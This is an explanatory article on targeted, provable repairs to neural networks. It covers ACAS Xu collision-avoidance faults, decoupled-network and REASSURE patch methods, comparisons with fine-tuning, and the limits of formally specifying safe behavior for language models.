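# Can targeted repairs to neural networks fix unsafe behavior without breaking other behavior?

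## What is a targeted repair, and how is its success judged?

A targeted repair is a change to a trained neural network that corrects a known fault without changing the rest of the network's behavior. That behavior comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, so a programmer cannot fix a mistake by finding and rewriting a faulty line of code. Two research communities work on the problem. Software verification researchers look for changes that come with a proof. Language model researchers mostly use model editing, which makes a small computed change intended to alter one fact or behavior, but provides no proof. The common alternative to both is to train the network further and test it again.

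The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which researchers then compressed into 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found encounters in which the networks' advice causes the collision. In one, a fast intruder comes up from behind at the same altitude, and the slower aircraft is already clear of its path. When the intruder is still about 54,500 feet away, the system starts advising right turns and continues for most of a minute, which steers the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path. The two end up about 250 feet apart, well within the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

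The obvious way to fix this fault is to retrain the network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) planned to do this for a different fault in the same family of networks. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) object that retraining is slow, the original data may be private or lost, and the retrained network can have new faults anywhere.

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and corrects its errors with a lookup table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run simplified collision-avoidance networks on every point of a grid of encounters and store the right answer wherever the network gets it wrong. The system checks this small table first. Their best-balanced networks get at least 97% of the grid right, and the table covers the rest. The method is hard to improve on where it applies,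 but it requires a list of every input and the right answer for each. The remaining option is to change the network's parameters.

### What there is to change

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. These pass through layers of nodes. A node multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), to the sum, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. The network outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

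Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, and each node is either on or off for a given input. Inputs that share the same on-off pattern make up a linear region. Within a region, the network is a single linear function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which makes exact reasoning about it possible. Most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU and have no such regions.

Logits are the raw scores at the end of a network. The highest score usually determines the output, but in the aircraft networks the lowest does. A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One answer is therefore a sequence of hundreds of next-token predictions.

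Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller set of new examples, adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is a version that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it has about 4.2 million entries, while the two thin matrices together have only 32,768 when their narrow side is 8. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, used LoRA to adapt a language model by training a number of parameters equal to 0.16% of its total. Neither kind of fine-tuning controls what happens on a particular input. A step that fixes one failure may flip an answer that was right, as Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *WARP*.

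### Scoring a repair

Before a network can be repaired, someone has to state what counts as correct. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) defines a specification as a pair of sets, one of inputs and one of allowed outputs. A network f meets the specification if f(x) is in the output set for every x in the input set. The repair set contains the inputs for which the repair must correct the network's output. The protected set, which Hsu and colleagues call the "remain set", contains inputs for which the network must keep its old answers.

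The usual measures are easiest to keep apart with some invented counts.

| Inputs | Number | Right before | Right after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 100 | 0 | 98 | Efficacy 98% |
| Similar faulty inputs outside the repair set | 200 | 0 | 150 | Generalization 75% |
| Protected set | 50 | 50 | 50 | All old answers kept |
| Unrelated inputs | 1,000 | 940 | 925 | Drawdown 1.5 points |

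Efficacy is the share of the repair set that the network gets right after the repair. Here two known faults remain, whereas a method that provably fixes the whole repair set would leave none. Generalization is how far the repair also corrects the network's errors on similar inputs outside the repair set. Without it, the network has in effect memorized a list. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs, which here is 1.5 percentage points (from 94.0% to 92.5%).

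Locality, the extent to which behavior on unrelated inputs stays the same, is a stricter measure than drawdown. Suppose 25 of the 940 right answers became wrong, 10 wrong answers became right, and 5 wrong answers changed to other wrong answers. Accuracy falls by 15 answers in a thousand, but 40 answers have changed, and 25 of those are new errors.

In practice, one repair can generalize better than another and still be worse overall because it breaks more correct behavior. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired one of the aircraft networks, which gave forbidden advice in some encounters with a large vertical separation, and compared their provable method with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning generalized slightly better, leaving 216 of 5,466 similar faulty inputs wrong, against 290 for the provable repair. But on another 5,466 inputs that the original network had got right, fine-tuning broke 650, a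 drawdown of 11.9 points, while the provable repair broke none. Fine-tuning also raised errors from 3 to 181 on the data it trained on, a sample of the repair set, which included many inputs that were right to begin with.

### Three meanings of "nothing else broke"

Researchers mean different things when they promise that a repair spares other behavior. Fu and Li's method adds a small patch network around the fault and leaves outputs exactly unchanged in any linear region that does not touch the repaired one. Hsu and colleagues preserve the network's answers on a list of protected inputs. For each input, they require the logit gap, the score of the old answer minus the score of its strongest competitor, to stay above a set margin. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) study in *RL's Razor* how fine-tuning on a new task erodes old skills, and they count a drop in average score on a range of unrelated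 benchmarks as forgetting.

A repair to the collision-avoidance network might concern only encounters closer than 1,000 feet and be checked on a list of 1,000 encounters farther out. If the repair leaves the network's function unchanged beyond 1,000 feet, every encounter at that range keeps its advice, whether or not it is on the list. If it guarantees only the advice on the list, an unlisted encounter that falls between two listed ones can get the opposite advice, and the scores for listed encounters may have shifted almost enough to change their advice. If the repair only has to keep accuracy on the list at 95%, it can break twenty right answers as long as it corrects twenty wrong ones, even if all twenty new errors are in head-on approaches.

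This ordering holds when the promises apply to the same inputs. A guarantee on 50 protected inputs does not cover a benchmark of 10,000 other questions.

A severely damaged model can also keep a fairly high benchmark average. Subramanian and colleagues set a few individual weights to zero in OLMo-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, a level at which a model can hardly write a sentence. Yet its score on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, because picking the most likely of four given answers is much easier than producing one.

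### Small changes to weights, large changes to behavior

A repair that changes few weights can still do damage, as the OLMo-7B example shows, where the damage came from a handful of weights out of seven billion. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines the repair problem as whether changing at most k weights can make every input in a given set produce an allowed output. The reason for the limit is that a patch must be small enough for the rest of the safety case to still hold. But the definition places no condition on inputs outside the set, so it relies on k alone to preserve the model's behavior on them, and limiting the number of changed weights does this poorly.

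A single weight in a ReLU network can control both where a linear region lies and what the network computes inside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur give a small example network with one input x, one output and three ReLU nodes. One node computes max(0, x − 1), so it switches on at x = 1. Changing its weight from 1 to 2 makes it compute max(0, 2x − 1), which switches on at x = 0.5. This moves the border between two linear regions and also changes the function beyond it. The output there used to be flat at −1, but now it rises, reaching +1 at x = 2. In a deep network, every later layer passes such a shift along. Decoupled networks are one way to avoid this, because they separate the two roles.

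A large edit doesn't necessarily have a large effect, either. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights they could find in five other language models, with no measurable effect. In their tests, LoRA raised a smaller OLMo model's science-question score from 61% to about 67%, even though it alters every entry of the matrices it corrects.

It makes more sense to measure the distance between the old and new models' outputs than between their weights. For language models, the usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the sum over all outputs y of π₀(y) · log(π₀(y)/π(y)), where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of y under the old and new models. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives low probability to outputs that were likely under the old one. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned models in many ways and found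 that the KL divergence on the new task consistently tracked forgetting, while the size of the weight change did not. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

Later checks found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though with just six data points per combination of model and task. So output distance is probably the better guide of the two, but a small KL divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its performance on other tasks.

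### Which faults can be written down

All of this requires a specification, which can be written for the aircraft. Katz and colleagues turned "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" into bounds on the five inputs: a distance of 250 to 400 feet, an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at most 400 feet per second. Within these bounds, "strong right" must have the lowest score. They then proved that one of the networks satisfies this rule for all of the infinitely many encounters within the bounds. "Never turn toward the intruder" can be specified in the same way. When the angle is to the left, neither left turn may have the lowest score, and the same applies to right turns when the angle is to the right.

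But the rule is only a proxy for the actual goal of avoiding collisions. In the encounter Bak and Tran found, the intruder starts behind and slightly to the left, so a ban on turning toward its side would have allowed the first ten right-turn advisories. They stress that rules about single advisories cannot prove the whole system safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the system advises next.

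Fairness is harder to specify, but a repair can target an exactly defined property as a substitute. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, require consistent outputs across a defined set of inputs around each person's record, such as copies that differ only in a sensitive attribute. A program can check this property, but a network that passes may still be unfair, for example by penalizing people for an address that correlates with their ethnicity.

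"Never help with harm" doesn't fit either half of the definition. The input set would have to contain every request for harmful help, in any wording or language, and numerical bounds can't pick those requests out. A specification also requires the input to determine which outputs are acceptable, but a worried parent and a poisoner can ask in identical words which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Inequalities between logits can't define the output set either, because whether a paragraph helps someone do harm depends on what it says and what the reader already knows.

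Engineers can write down only narrower requirements. For example, they can require that the first token of a refusal get the highest logit on each of 500 harmful prompts. A repaired model could provably meet that requirement and still apologize and then answer, or answer a harmful prompt that isn't on the list. Engineers can also have a second model judge the replies and define harm as whatever it flags. That definition is exact enough to test against and, in principle, to prove things about, but any proof would apply to the second model's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

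## How can a weight change be proved to fix a fault?

To prove a repair, one must show that the new weights give an allowed output on every input in the repair set. The most direct way to find such weights is to treat them as unknowns, write the specification as constraints on them, and give the constraints to a solver. This works on toy networks but soon becomes infeasible on larger ones, because the unknown weights are multiplied together and ReLU nodes switch on and off as the weights change.

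### Why not solve for all the weights?

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, illustrate the problem on a network with two inputs, two ReLU nodes and two outputs, where the higher output wins. On the input (3, 4) the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second label, and the repair should make it pick the first. If all eight weights may change, by amounts w₁ to w₈, the first output becomes

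(1 + w₅) · max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) + (−1 + w₇) · max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

Multiplying this out gives products of unknowns such as w₁w₅, and each extra layer adds another factor. The max terms add kinks. For instance, w₁ and w₃ have no effect until 3w₁ + 4w₃ exceeds 5. A solver that improves the weights in small steps can easily get stuck far from the best answer.

The products alone make the problem hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves this for networks with no ReLU, whose nodes only compute weighted sums. Even for one fixed input, deciding whether weights within given limits can produce an allowed output is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. Narrowing the limits doesn't make the problem easier. However, the proof only covers networks that use some weights in two places, as image-recognition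 networks do.

Goldberger and colleagues avoid the products by changing only one layer. The values entering that layer and all the weights after it are then known numbers. This lets them use existing verification tools, which search for an input that makes a given network produce a given kind of output. They build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes, then use the tool to search for changes below some limit that make the answer right. They repeat the search with different limits to narrow down the size of the smallest change that works.

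Any ReLU node from the changed layer onward may still be on or off depending on the weight changes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The construction also needs a copy of the network for every faulty input. Goldberger and colleagues tried it on a collision-avoidance network that broke a rule allowing only a weak turn or no turn in certain encounters. They corrected one known violation, ran a verifier to find another, and repaired the network again to correct both. After the third repair, the verifier ran for several days without an answer, and they stopped it. They had corrected the violations they found but had not proved that the network obeyed the rule. A follow-up, *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), addressed changes to several layers.

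The output layer is an easier case because it has no ReLU. If only that layer changes, no ReLU switches on or off and no unknowns are multiplied together. In the small example, raising one output weight by 1 and lowering another by 1 brings both outputs to 0, a tie, which satisfies the constraint.

### Separating the switches from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to make every layer as easy to repair as the output layer. A weight normally affects both the borders of the network's linear regions and the function inside them. Their decoupled network separates these roles by using two copies of the original network, one for the borders and one for the function.

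One copy, the activation channel, processes the input as usual and is used only to determine which nodes are on. The other copy, the value channel, processes the same input but doesn't apply ReLU to its sums. If a node is on in the activation channel, the matching node in the value channel outputs its sum unchanged, even when the sum is negative. If the node is off, the matching node outputs zero. The value channel's output is the output of the whole network. Both copies start with the same weights, so the decoupled network initially computes what the original did. A repair changes one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel unchanged, so the borders between linear regions don't move.

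For any one input, the output is now linear in the weights of the changed layer. The on-off pattern doesn't depend on those weights, and neither do the numbers entering the layer. Each node in the layer therefore adds up known numbers multiplied by unknown weights. After that, every node multiplies its sum by one or by zero, and every later layer adds up the results with known weights. The new output is

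N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ

where N(x) is the old output, Δ is the list of weight changes, and Jₓ is a table of known numbers (the Jacobian) that records how far each output moves per unit of change in each weight. In an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation for small changes, but in a decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size. Changing two layers at once would bring the products back, so the method repairs one layer at a time.

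Specifications for classifiers are usually linear too, because requiring one label to score higher than another is a linear inequality between outputs. Each faulty input therefore adds a few linear inequalities in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them all is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The size of Δ can be either the sum of the absolute weight changes or the largest of them.

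If the inequalities contradict one another, the solver proves that no change to that layer of the decoupled network can fix the whole repair set. A failed fine-tuning run doesn't rule out a fix, because a different learning rate might have worked.

For a finite list of inputs, the method also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. Each node in the value channel replaces the curve with its tangent at the input received by the matching node in the activation channel. Because the tangent is a straight line, the output is still linear in the weights.

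### A repair worked out by hand

Sotoudeh and Thakur's three-node example network is small enough to repair by hand. When x is between 0 and 1, only the second node is on, and the output is −x. When x is above 1, the third node adds x − 1, which keeps the output at −1. So the output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5.

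Let a be the change in the second node's weight, b the change in the third node's weight, and c the change in the third node's constant. In the decoupled network the outputs are:

- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5a
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The requirement at 0.5 means a must be between 0.6 and 1. The requirement at 1.5 means −1.5a + 1.5b + c must be between 0.8 and 1, and increasing a makes 0.8 harder to reach. The repair with the smallest sum of changes therefore has a = 0.6, so 1.5b + c must be at least 1.7. Each unit of b adds 1.5 to this total and each unit of c adds 1, so the smallest repair keeps c at 0 and sets b to 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133.

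Substituting these values gives −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 at x = 0.5, and −1 − 0.9 + 1.7 = −0.2 at x = 1.5. Both outputs are only just allowed. The smallest change tends to put outputs on the edge of the allowed range, because moving them further inside would take a larger change. This makes the repair sensitive to rounding. If b is rounded down to 1.133, the output at x = 1.5 is −0.2005, which breaks the specification. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a small margin. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* makes the more general point that searching over continuous weights and then rounding them is a different problem from searching over the rounded values directly.

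The same new weights would fail in the original network. Its third node would compute max(0, 2.133x − 1), which switches on at about x = 0.47 instead of x = 1. The node would then be on at x = 0.5 and push the output there up to −0.73, outside the allowed range. In the decoupled network, the third node still switches on at x = 1, so it is off at x = 0.5 and doesn't raise the output.

But decoupling makes the repaired network discontinuous, as Fu and Li point out, so two almost identical inputs can get very different outputs. In this example, the repaired output approaches −1.6 as x approaches 1 from below, but is about −0.47 just above 1. The original output was −1 on both sides. The repaired network also needs software that can run two channels. Later methods, such as the one in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), remove this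 requirement.

### From single inputs to whole regions

A rule for a collision-avoidance system covers infinitely many encounters, so correcting a finite list of them can't prove that the network follows the rule. But a ReLU network computes a linear function within each of its linear regions, and a linear function on a region with flat sides takes its highest and lowest values at the corners. If linear inequalities define the allowed outputs, and the output at every corner is allowed, then every output in the region is allowed. Changing the value channel doesn't move the regions, so corners found before the repair are still corners afterward. Sotoudeh and Thakur can therefore repair a whole region by correcting the outputs at its finitely many corners.

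Suppose the small network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this range into two segments, and checking their four ends is enough to prove that the requirement holds for the whole range. The ends are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with 1 counted twice because the repaired function might jump there. At 0.5, the requirement gives a ≥ −0.2. At 1, approached from below, the output is −1 − a, which gives a ≤ −0.2. So a must be −0.2, and b and c can stay at 0. The repaired output falls from −0.4 to −0.8 between 0.5 and 1, then rises to −0.7 at 1.5.

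The difficulty is that the number of corners grows quickly with the dimension of the input set. A network with m nodes is expected to have on the order of mⁿ linear regions inside an n-dimensional set of inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired only lines and flat two-dimensional slices. Proofs about infinitely many inputs can use computed bounds on the network's output instead of corners, as the fairness repairs of Ma and colleagues do.

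### Three tests against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with two kinds of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning adjusts all the weights until the network gets every example in the repair set right. A more cautious version holds out a quarter of the repair set, trains only one layer, penalizes large changes, and stops when accuracy on the held-out examples starts to fall.

The researchers first repaired SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network with 727,626 parameters, which they cut down to nine classes. It correctly labeled 93.6% of ordinary photos, but only 18.6% of 752 photos from a collection that such networks commonly get wrong. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately, using all 752 photos as the repair set. The solver found a repair for seven layers, proved that no repair existed for two, and ran out of time on one.

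The best of the seven repairs got all 752 photos right, lost 5.3 points of accuracy on ordinary photos, and took eight and a half minutes. Two runs of plain fine-tuning also got all 752 right, but they lost 13.4 and 15.4 points on ordinary photos and took between one and three hours. Cautious fine-tuning lost no accuracy on ordinary photos, but it hardly repaired anything and got at most 19.4% of the difficult photos right.

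The 5.3-point drawdown depends heavily on the choice of layer. The worst of the seven repairs had a drawdown of 58.8 points, even though it came with the same proof. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer by its drawdown on the same 500 or so photos for which they report the result, so 5.3 points is probably a slight underestimate. Later layers did consistently better, so an engineer could start there. This test can't show whether repairs generalize, because the difficult photos had no common feature for a repair to learn.

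The second test did measure generalization. A small network for reading handwritten digits got 96.5% of clean images right, but only 19.5% of images with artificial fog. Each item in the repair set was a line from a clean image to its foggy version, and the specification required the correct digit at every point along the line, which covers every amount of fog in between. One hundred lines produced 16,024 corner points. The table lists, in percentage points, the accuracy gained on 10,000 other foggy images and lost on their clean versions.

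| Method | Gained on fog, 10 lines | Lost on clean, 10 lines | Gained on fog, 100 lines | Lost on clean, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, layer 2 | 30.7 | 1.3 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Provable repair, layer 3 | 32.1 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, better settings | 27.5 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning, worse settings | 4.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 |

With 10 lines, both provable repairs beat fine-tuning on both measures. With 100 lines, the better-tuned run reached 79.5% accuracy on foggy digits, against 62.4% and 65.5% for the provable repairs. It lost slightly more accuracy on clean digits than the layer 2 repair but clearly less than the layer 3 repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur understate these results when they describe fine-tuning's advantage in generalization as slight and accompanied by higher drawdown. For an engineer with plenty of examples who mainly wants better accuracy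 in fog, fine-tuning was the better repair here, and it took under two seconds.

Provable repair still had two advantages. It guaranteed the right answer at every point on every line, whereas fine-tuning trained on points sampled from the lines and gave no guarantee for the points between them. It also didn't require choosing a learning rate. With the worse settings and 50 lines, fine-tuning started badly, never recovered, and ended up performing close to chance.

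The third test was on the collision-avoidance network that gave forbidden advice at large vertical separations. The rule it broke covers a five-dimensional set of encounters, which has too many corner points, and allows either of two advisories, a choice that a linear program can't express. So the researchers repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations, and at each corner point they required whichever allowed advisory the network already ranked higher. The slices had more than 150,000 corner points. The linear program had a solution only for the last layer, and that repair took 21 seconds.

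The provable repair broke none of 5,466 correct answers outside the repaired slices. Plain fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations but broke hundreds of correct answers. The researchers stopped fine-tuning after 78 minutes, when the network still got some of its training sample wrong.

Cautious fine-tuning was a much stronger competitor. When it trained either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 unseen violations, with a drawdown of less than one point. On the repair set itself, however, the network got between 10 and 50 of the sampled points wrong afterward, depending on the layer, compared with 3 before the repair. Those errors are a tiny fraction of the sample, which was about as large as the list of corners, and by average behavior this may well have been the best of the three repairs. But it can't show that the network obeys the rule everywhere on those ten slices,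 as the provable repair can.

### What the proof covers

Solving the linear program for a chosen layer either finds weights that give correct outputs on the whole repair set or proves that none exist. Any repair it finds is provably the smallest possible change to that layer, by the engineer's chosen measure of size. A smaller repair may exist in another layer or a combination of layers.

The proof covers only inputs in the repair set. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimize the weight change, hoping this will preserve other behavior, but they can only check this by testing. The 5,466 answers that the repair did not break cover only a sample of encounters in one network.

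Goldberger and colleagues' experiments with watermarks illustrate how little a minimal weight change can guarantee. A network's owner can train it to give an odd answer on a particular image, called a watermark, in order to recognize stolen copies. Removing a watermark means changing the answer on that one image, so the repair set contains a single input. For each of 100 watermarks, the researchers computed the smallest change to the output layer of a digit-reading network that would remove it.

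Removing a watermark by minimizing the largest single weight change lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 87% on average. Minimizing the sum of the changes instead lowered it only to 94% on average, but to 56% in the worst case. For one watermark, the first method changed nearly all of the layer's 1,500 weights by up to about 0.3, while the second changed a single weight by about 35. Each change was provably the smallest possible by its own measure. Removing five watermarks at once with the first method left an average accuracy of 59%, and removing all 100 left 5%.

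Decoupled networks have the same weakness. In the following tests by Fu and Li, who were proposing a rival method, Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair provably fixed every repair set but lowered the network's accuracy. On a simplified collision-avoidance network, repairing 20 faulty linear regions, in which the intruder approached from the left, lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 83.1%. It also broke 8% of the regions where the network had correctly handled an intruder from the right. On a larger image-recognition network, repairing 10 photos lowered accuracy by one point, but repairing 50 lowered it by 14, from 83.1% to 68.9%.

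The proof is useful when the repair set itself is what matters, as with a safety rule for a known set of encounters. It doesn't replace testing on other inputs. To prove anything about those inputs, a method has to directly limit how much the repair changes the network's behavior, as patch networks do.

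## Can a repair be proved to leave other inputs unchanged?

A repair can be proved to leave other inputs unchanged if it adds a correction to the network's output that is exactly zero on those inputs. Changing a weight can't do this, because the change can affect any input that turns on the weight's node. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds a small network, called a patch, that acts only on the linear region around the fault and a thin strip just outside it. But such a local patch often corrects no other faults.

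### Building the patch

REASSURE starts from a faulty input and finds the linear region that contains it. Each ReLU node is either on or off at that input, and the condition for it to stay that way is a linear inequality. Together, these inequalities define the region.

REASSURE then looks for a linear correction p(x) = cx + d to add to the network's output in that region. A linear program finds the c and d that keep the corrected output allowed at every point while making the largest correction as small as possible. Decoupled repair must list the region's corners, but Fu and Li avoid this by using duality, a standard technique that replaces a condition on every point of a region with a modest number of linear constraints. Their method can therefore repair whole regions of 784-pixel images.

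A support network then switches the correction off outside the region. If the region has n inequalities, let sᵢ be the margin by which an input satisfies inequality i, which is negative if the input violates it. The support network computes

t(s) = max(0, γs + 1) − max(0, γs)

g(x) = max(0, t(s₁) + … + t(sₙ) − n + 1)

The function t is 1 when the margin is zero or more, and drops to 0 as the margin falls to −1/γ. So g(x) is 1 everywhere in the region, and 0 for any input that violates some inequality by at least 1/γ. The engineer chooses γ, and a larger value makes the drop steeper. The patch is

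h(x) = max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as the correction can get, in either direction, for any input. Inside the region g(x) is 1, so the K terms cancel and the patch outputs p(x). Where g(x) is 0, both terms are zero and the patch outputs exactly 0. The repaired network's output is f(x) + h(x). It is still an ordinary ReLU network, and unlike a decoupled network it has no jumps in its output.

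### A two-input example

Fu and Li illustrate the method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1. Its output, max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), must stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) both nodes are on, and the output is 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6. In the region where both are on, the function is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which peaks at 3 when both inputs are 1. Adding the correction −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ lowers the peak to 2 and the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7.

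The point (0.2, 0.9) lies outside this region because 2x₁ − x₂ is −0.5 there, which turns the second node off. Two of the region's four inequalities keep the nodes on, and the other two keep the inputs at or below 1. Three of the four hold at this point, so with γ = 10 the support network outputs max(0, 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 4 + 1) = 0. The correction formula gives −0.55 here and K is 1, so the patch outputs max(0, −1.55) − max(0, −0.45) = 0, and the network's output stays at exactly 1.

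Just outside the border, the patch still has some effect. At (0.43, 0.9), where 2x₁ − x₂ is −0.04, the support network outputs 0.6, and the patch lowers the network's output from 1.23 to 0.965. If the repaired network is continuous, a repair that changes its output on the border must also change it immediately outside.

The printed correction is wrong at the corner (0.2, 0.4), where it takes the output from 0 to −0.3, below the lower limit. Multiplying the region's output by two-thirds would respect both limits and also change no output by more than 1. A simpler procedure in Fu and Li's appendix gives this answer.

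### What the theorems guarantee

Soundness means that the repaired network meets the specification. The proof assumes that the engineer has found and patched every faulty region; otherwise, it covers only the patched ones. If neighboring faulty regions were patched separately, both patches would act on their shared border and correct the output there twice. To avoid this, REASSURE applies the first correction to all the faulty regions, then adds the difference between the second and first corrections to all but the first region, and so on.

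REASSURE is complete, meaning that it can always find a patch. The network is linear inside the region, so a linear correction can cancel the network's output there and replace it with any constant. The linear program used to find the patch therefore always has a solution, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program had none for some layers.

The theorem on limited side effects guarantees that, if γ is large enough, the output doesn't change in any linear region that doesn't touch the patched one. In a region that does touch it, the output may change in the strip along the border, but a region that met the specification before the repair still meets it. This is because the output in the strip lies between a corrected value and an original one. Both are allowed, and the method requires the set of allowed outputs to be convex, so every value between them is allowed too.

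However, this covers only the specification being enforced. A patch that enforces "strong right" could also affect nearby inputs for which a different advisory is correct. Fu and Li also prove only that a large enough γ exists, and they leave calculating it to future work.

The patch minimizes changes to outputs, whereas the decoupled method minimizes changes to weights. Any other network that meets the specification and is linear on the patched region must change some output by at least as much as the patch does. But the patch can still change acceptable outputs inside the region. In the example, it lowers the output at (0.5, 0.5) from 1, which was well within the limits, to 0.5.

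### Tests against the decoupled method

Fu and Li compared the two methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits, on the simplified collision-avoidance network, and on AlexNet, an image-recognition network with about 60 million parameters that they cut down to ten classes. Both methods fixed every listed fault. The table shows the average output change over ordinary inputs, where 1 is the largest possible change.

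| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy, REASSURE | Accuracy, decoupled | Output change, REASSURE | Output change, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100 images repaired | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 0.0011 | 0.0916 |
| Collision avoidance, 87 regions repaired | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| AlexNet, 50 photos repaired | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 0.0079 | 0.3096 |

REASSURE did better in every row. The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap on the collision-avoidance network, because the table shows decoupled repair of the first hidden layer, which was the better choice. Decoupled repair of the last layer lowered accuracy to about 70% and broke two-thirds of the regions in which the network had correctly handled an intruder from the right, while REASSURE broke none of them.

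It also removed all 100 watermarks from the digit-recognition network that Goldberger and colleagues had studied. The network's accuracy stayed at 96.8%, compared with about 5% after their minimal weight changes.

Other researchers have had mixed results with REASSURE. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) compares it with their own weight-changing method on a network that controls the ankle of a powered prosthetic leg. For a fixed limit on the ankle angle, REASSURE repaired 97% of the violations and introduced no new ones. For a limit on how fast the angle may change, it repaired only 19% and made 85% of the safe test samples unsafe. It couldn't handle a third rule, which required the angle to be either below 1 degree or above 3 degrees in certain positions.

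The last two rules don't fit Fu and Li's definition of a specification. The speed limit depends on the previous angle, which is one of the network's inputs, but their definition fixes one set of allowed outputs for the whole input set. The third rule allows two separate ranges, which don't form the convex set that the definition requires. So these failures don't contradict the theorems, but both rules are ordinary requirements for a controller.

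*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that is harder to explain. Chi and colleagues gave REASSURE 500 known violations of a safety rule in each of 35 collision-avoidance networks. It fixed all of them and an average of 92% of other violations, but it also changed the networks' advice on 85% of the inputs in a separate test set. This could happen if most test inputs lay inside patched regions, or if the support networks didn't switch off steeply enough for the guarantee to apply. Chi and colleagues don't say which. The set-up may have been unfavorable to both REASSURE and the decoupled method, which changed 89% in the same test even though Sotoudeh and Thakur had found no broken answers in their own test of it on one such network.

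### The price of locality

The digit network's accuracy rose by one point after 100 repairs, and the repaired images account for the whole gain. Fu and Li took the 100 faulty images from the same 10,000-image test set that they used to measure accuracy, so correcting them adds exactly one point. Accuracy rose in the same proportion after fewer repairs, to 98.1% after 10, 98.2% after 20 and 98.5% after 50. About 100 other test images were still wrong at the end, and the patches had no measurable benefit for them. Retraining on the faulty images together with the original data reached 98.4% with 20 faulty images and 98.7% with 50, in each case roughly 20 more correct images than the repairs account for. With 100 faulty images, retraining had no such advantage.

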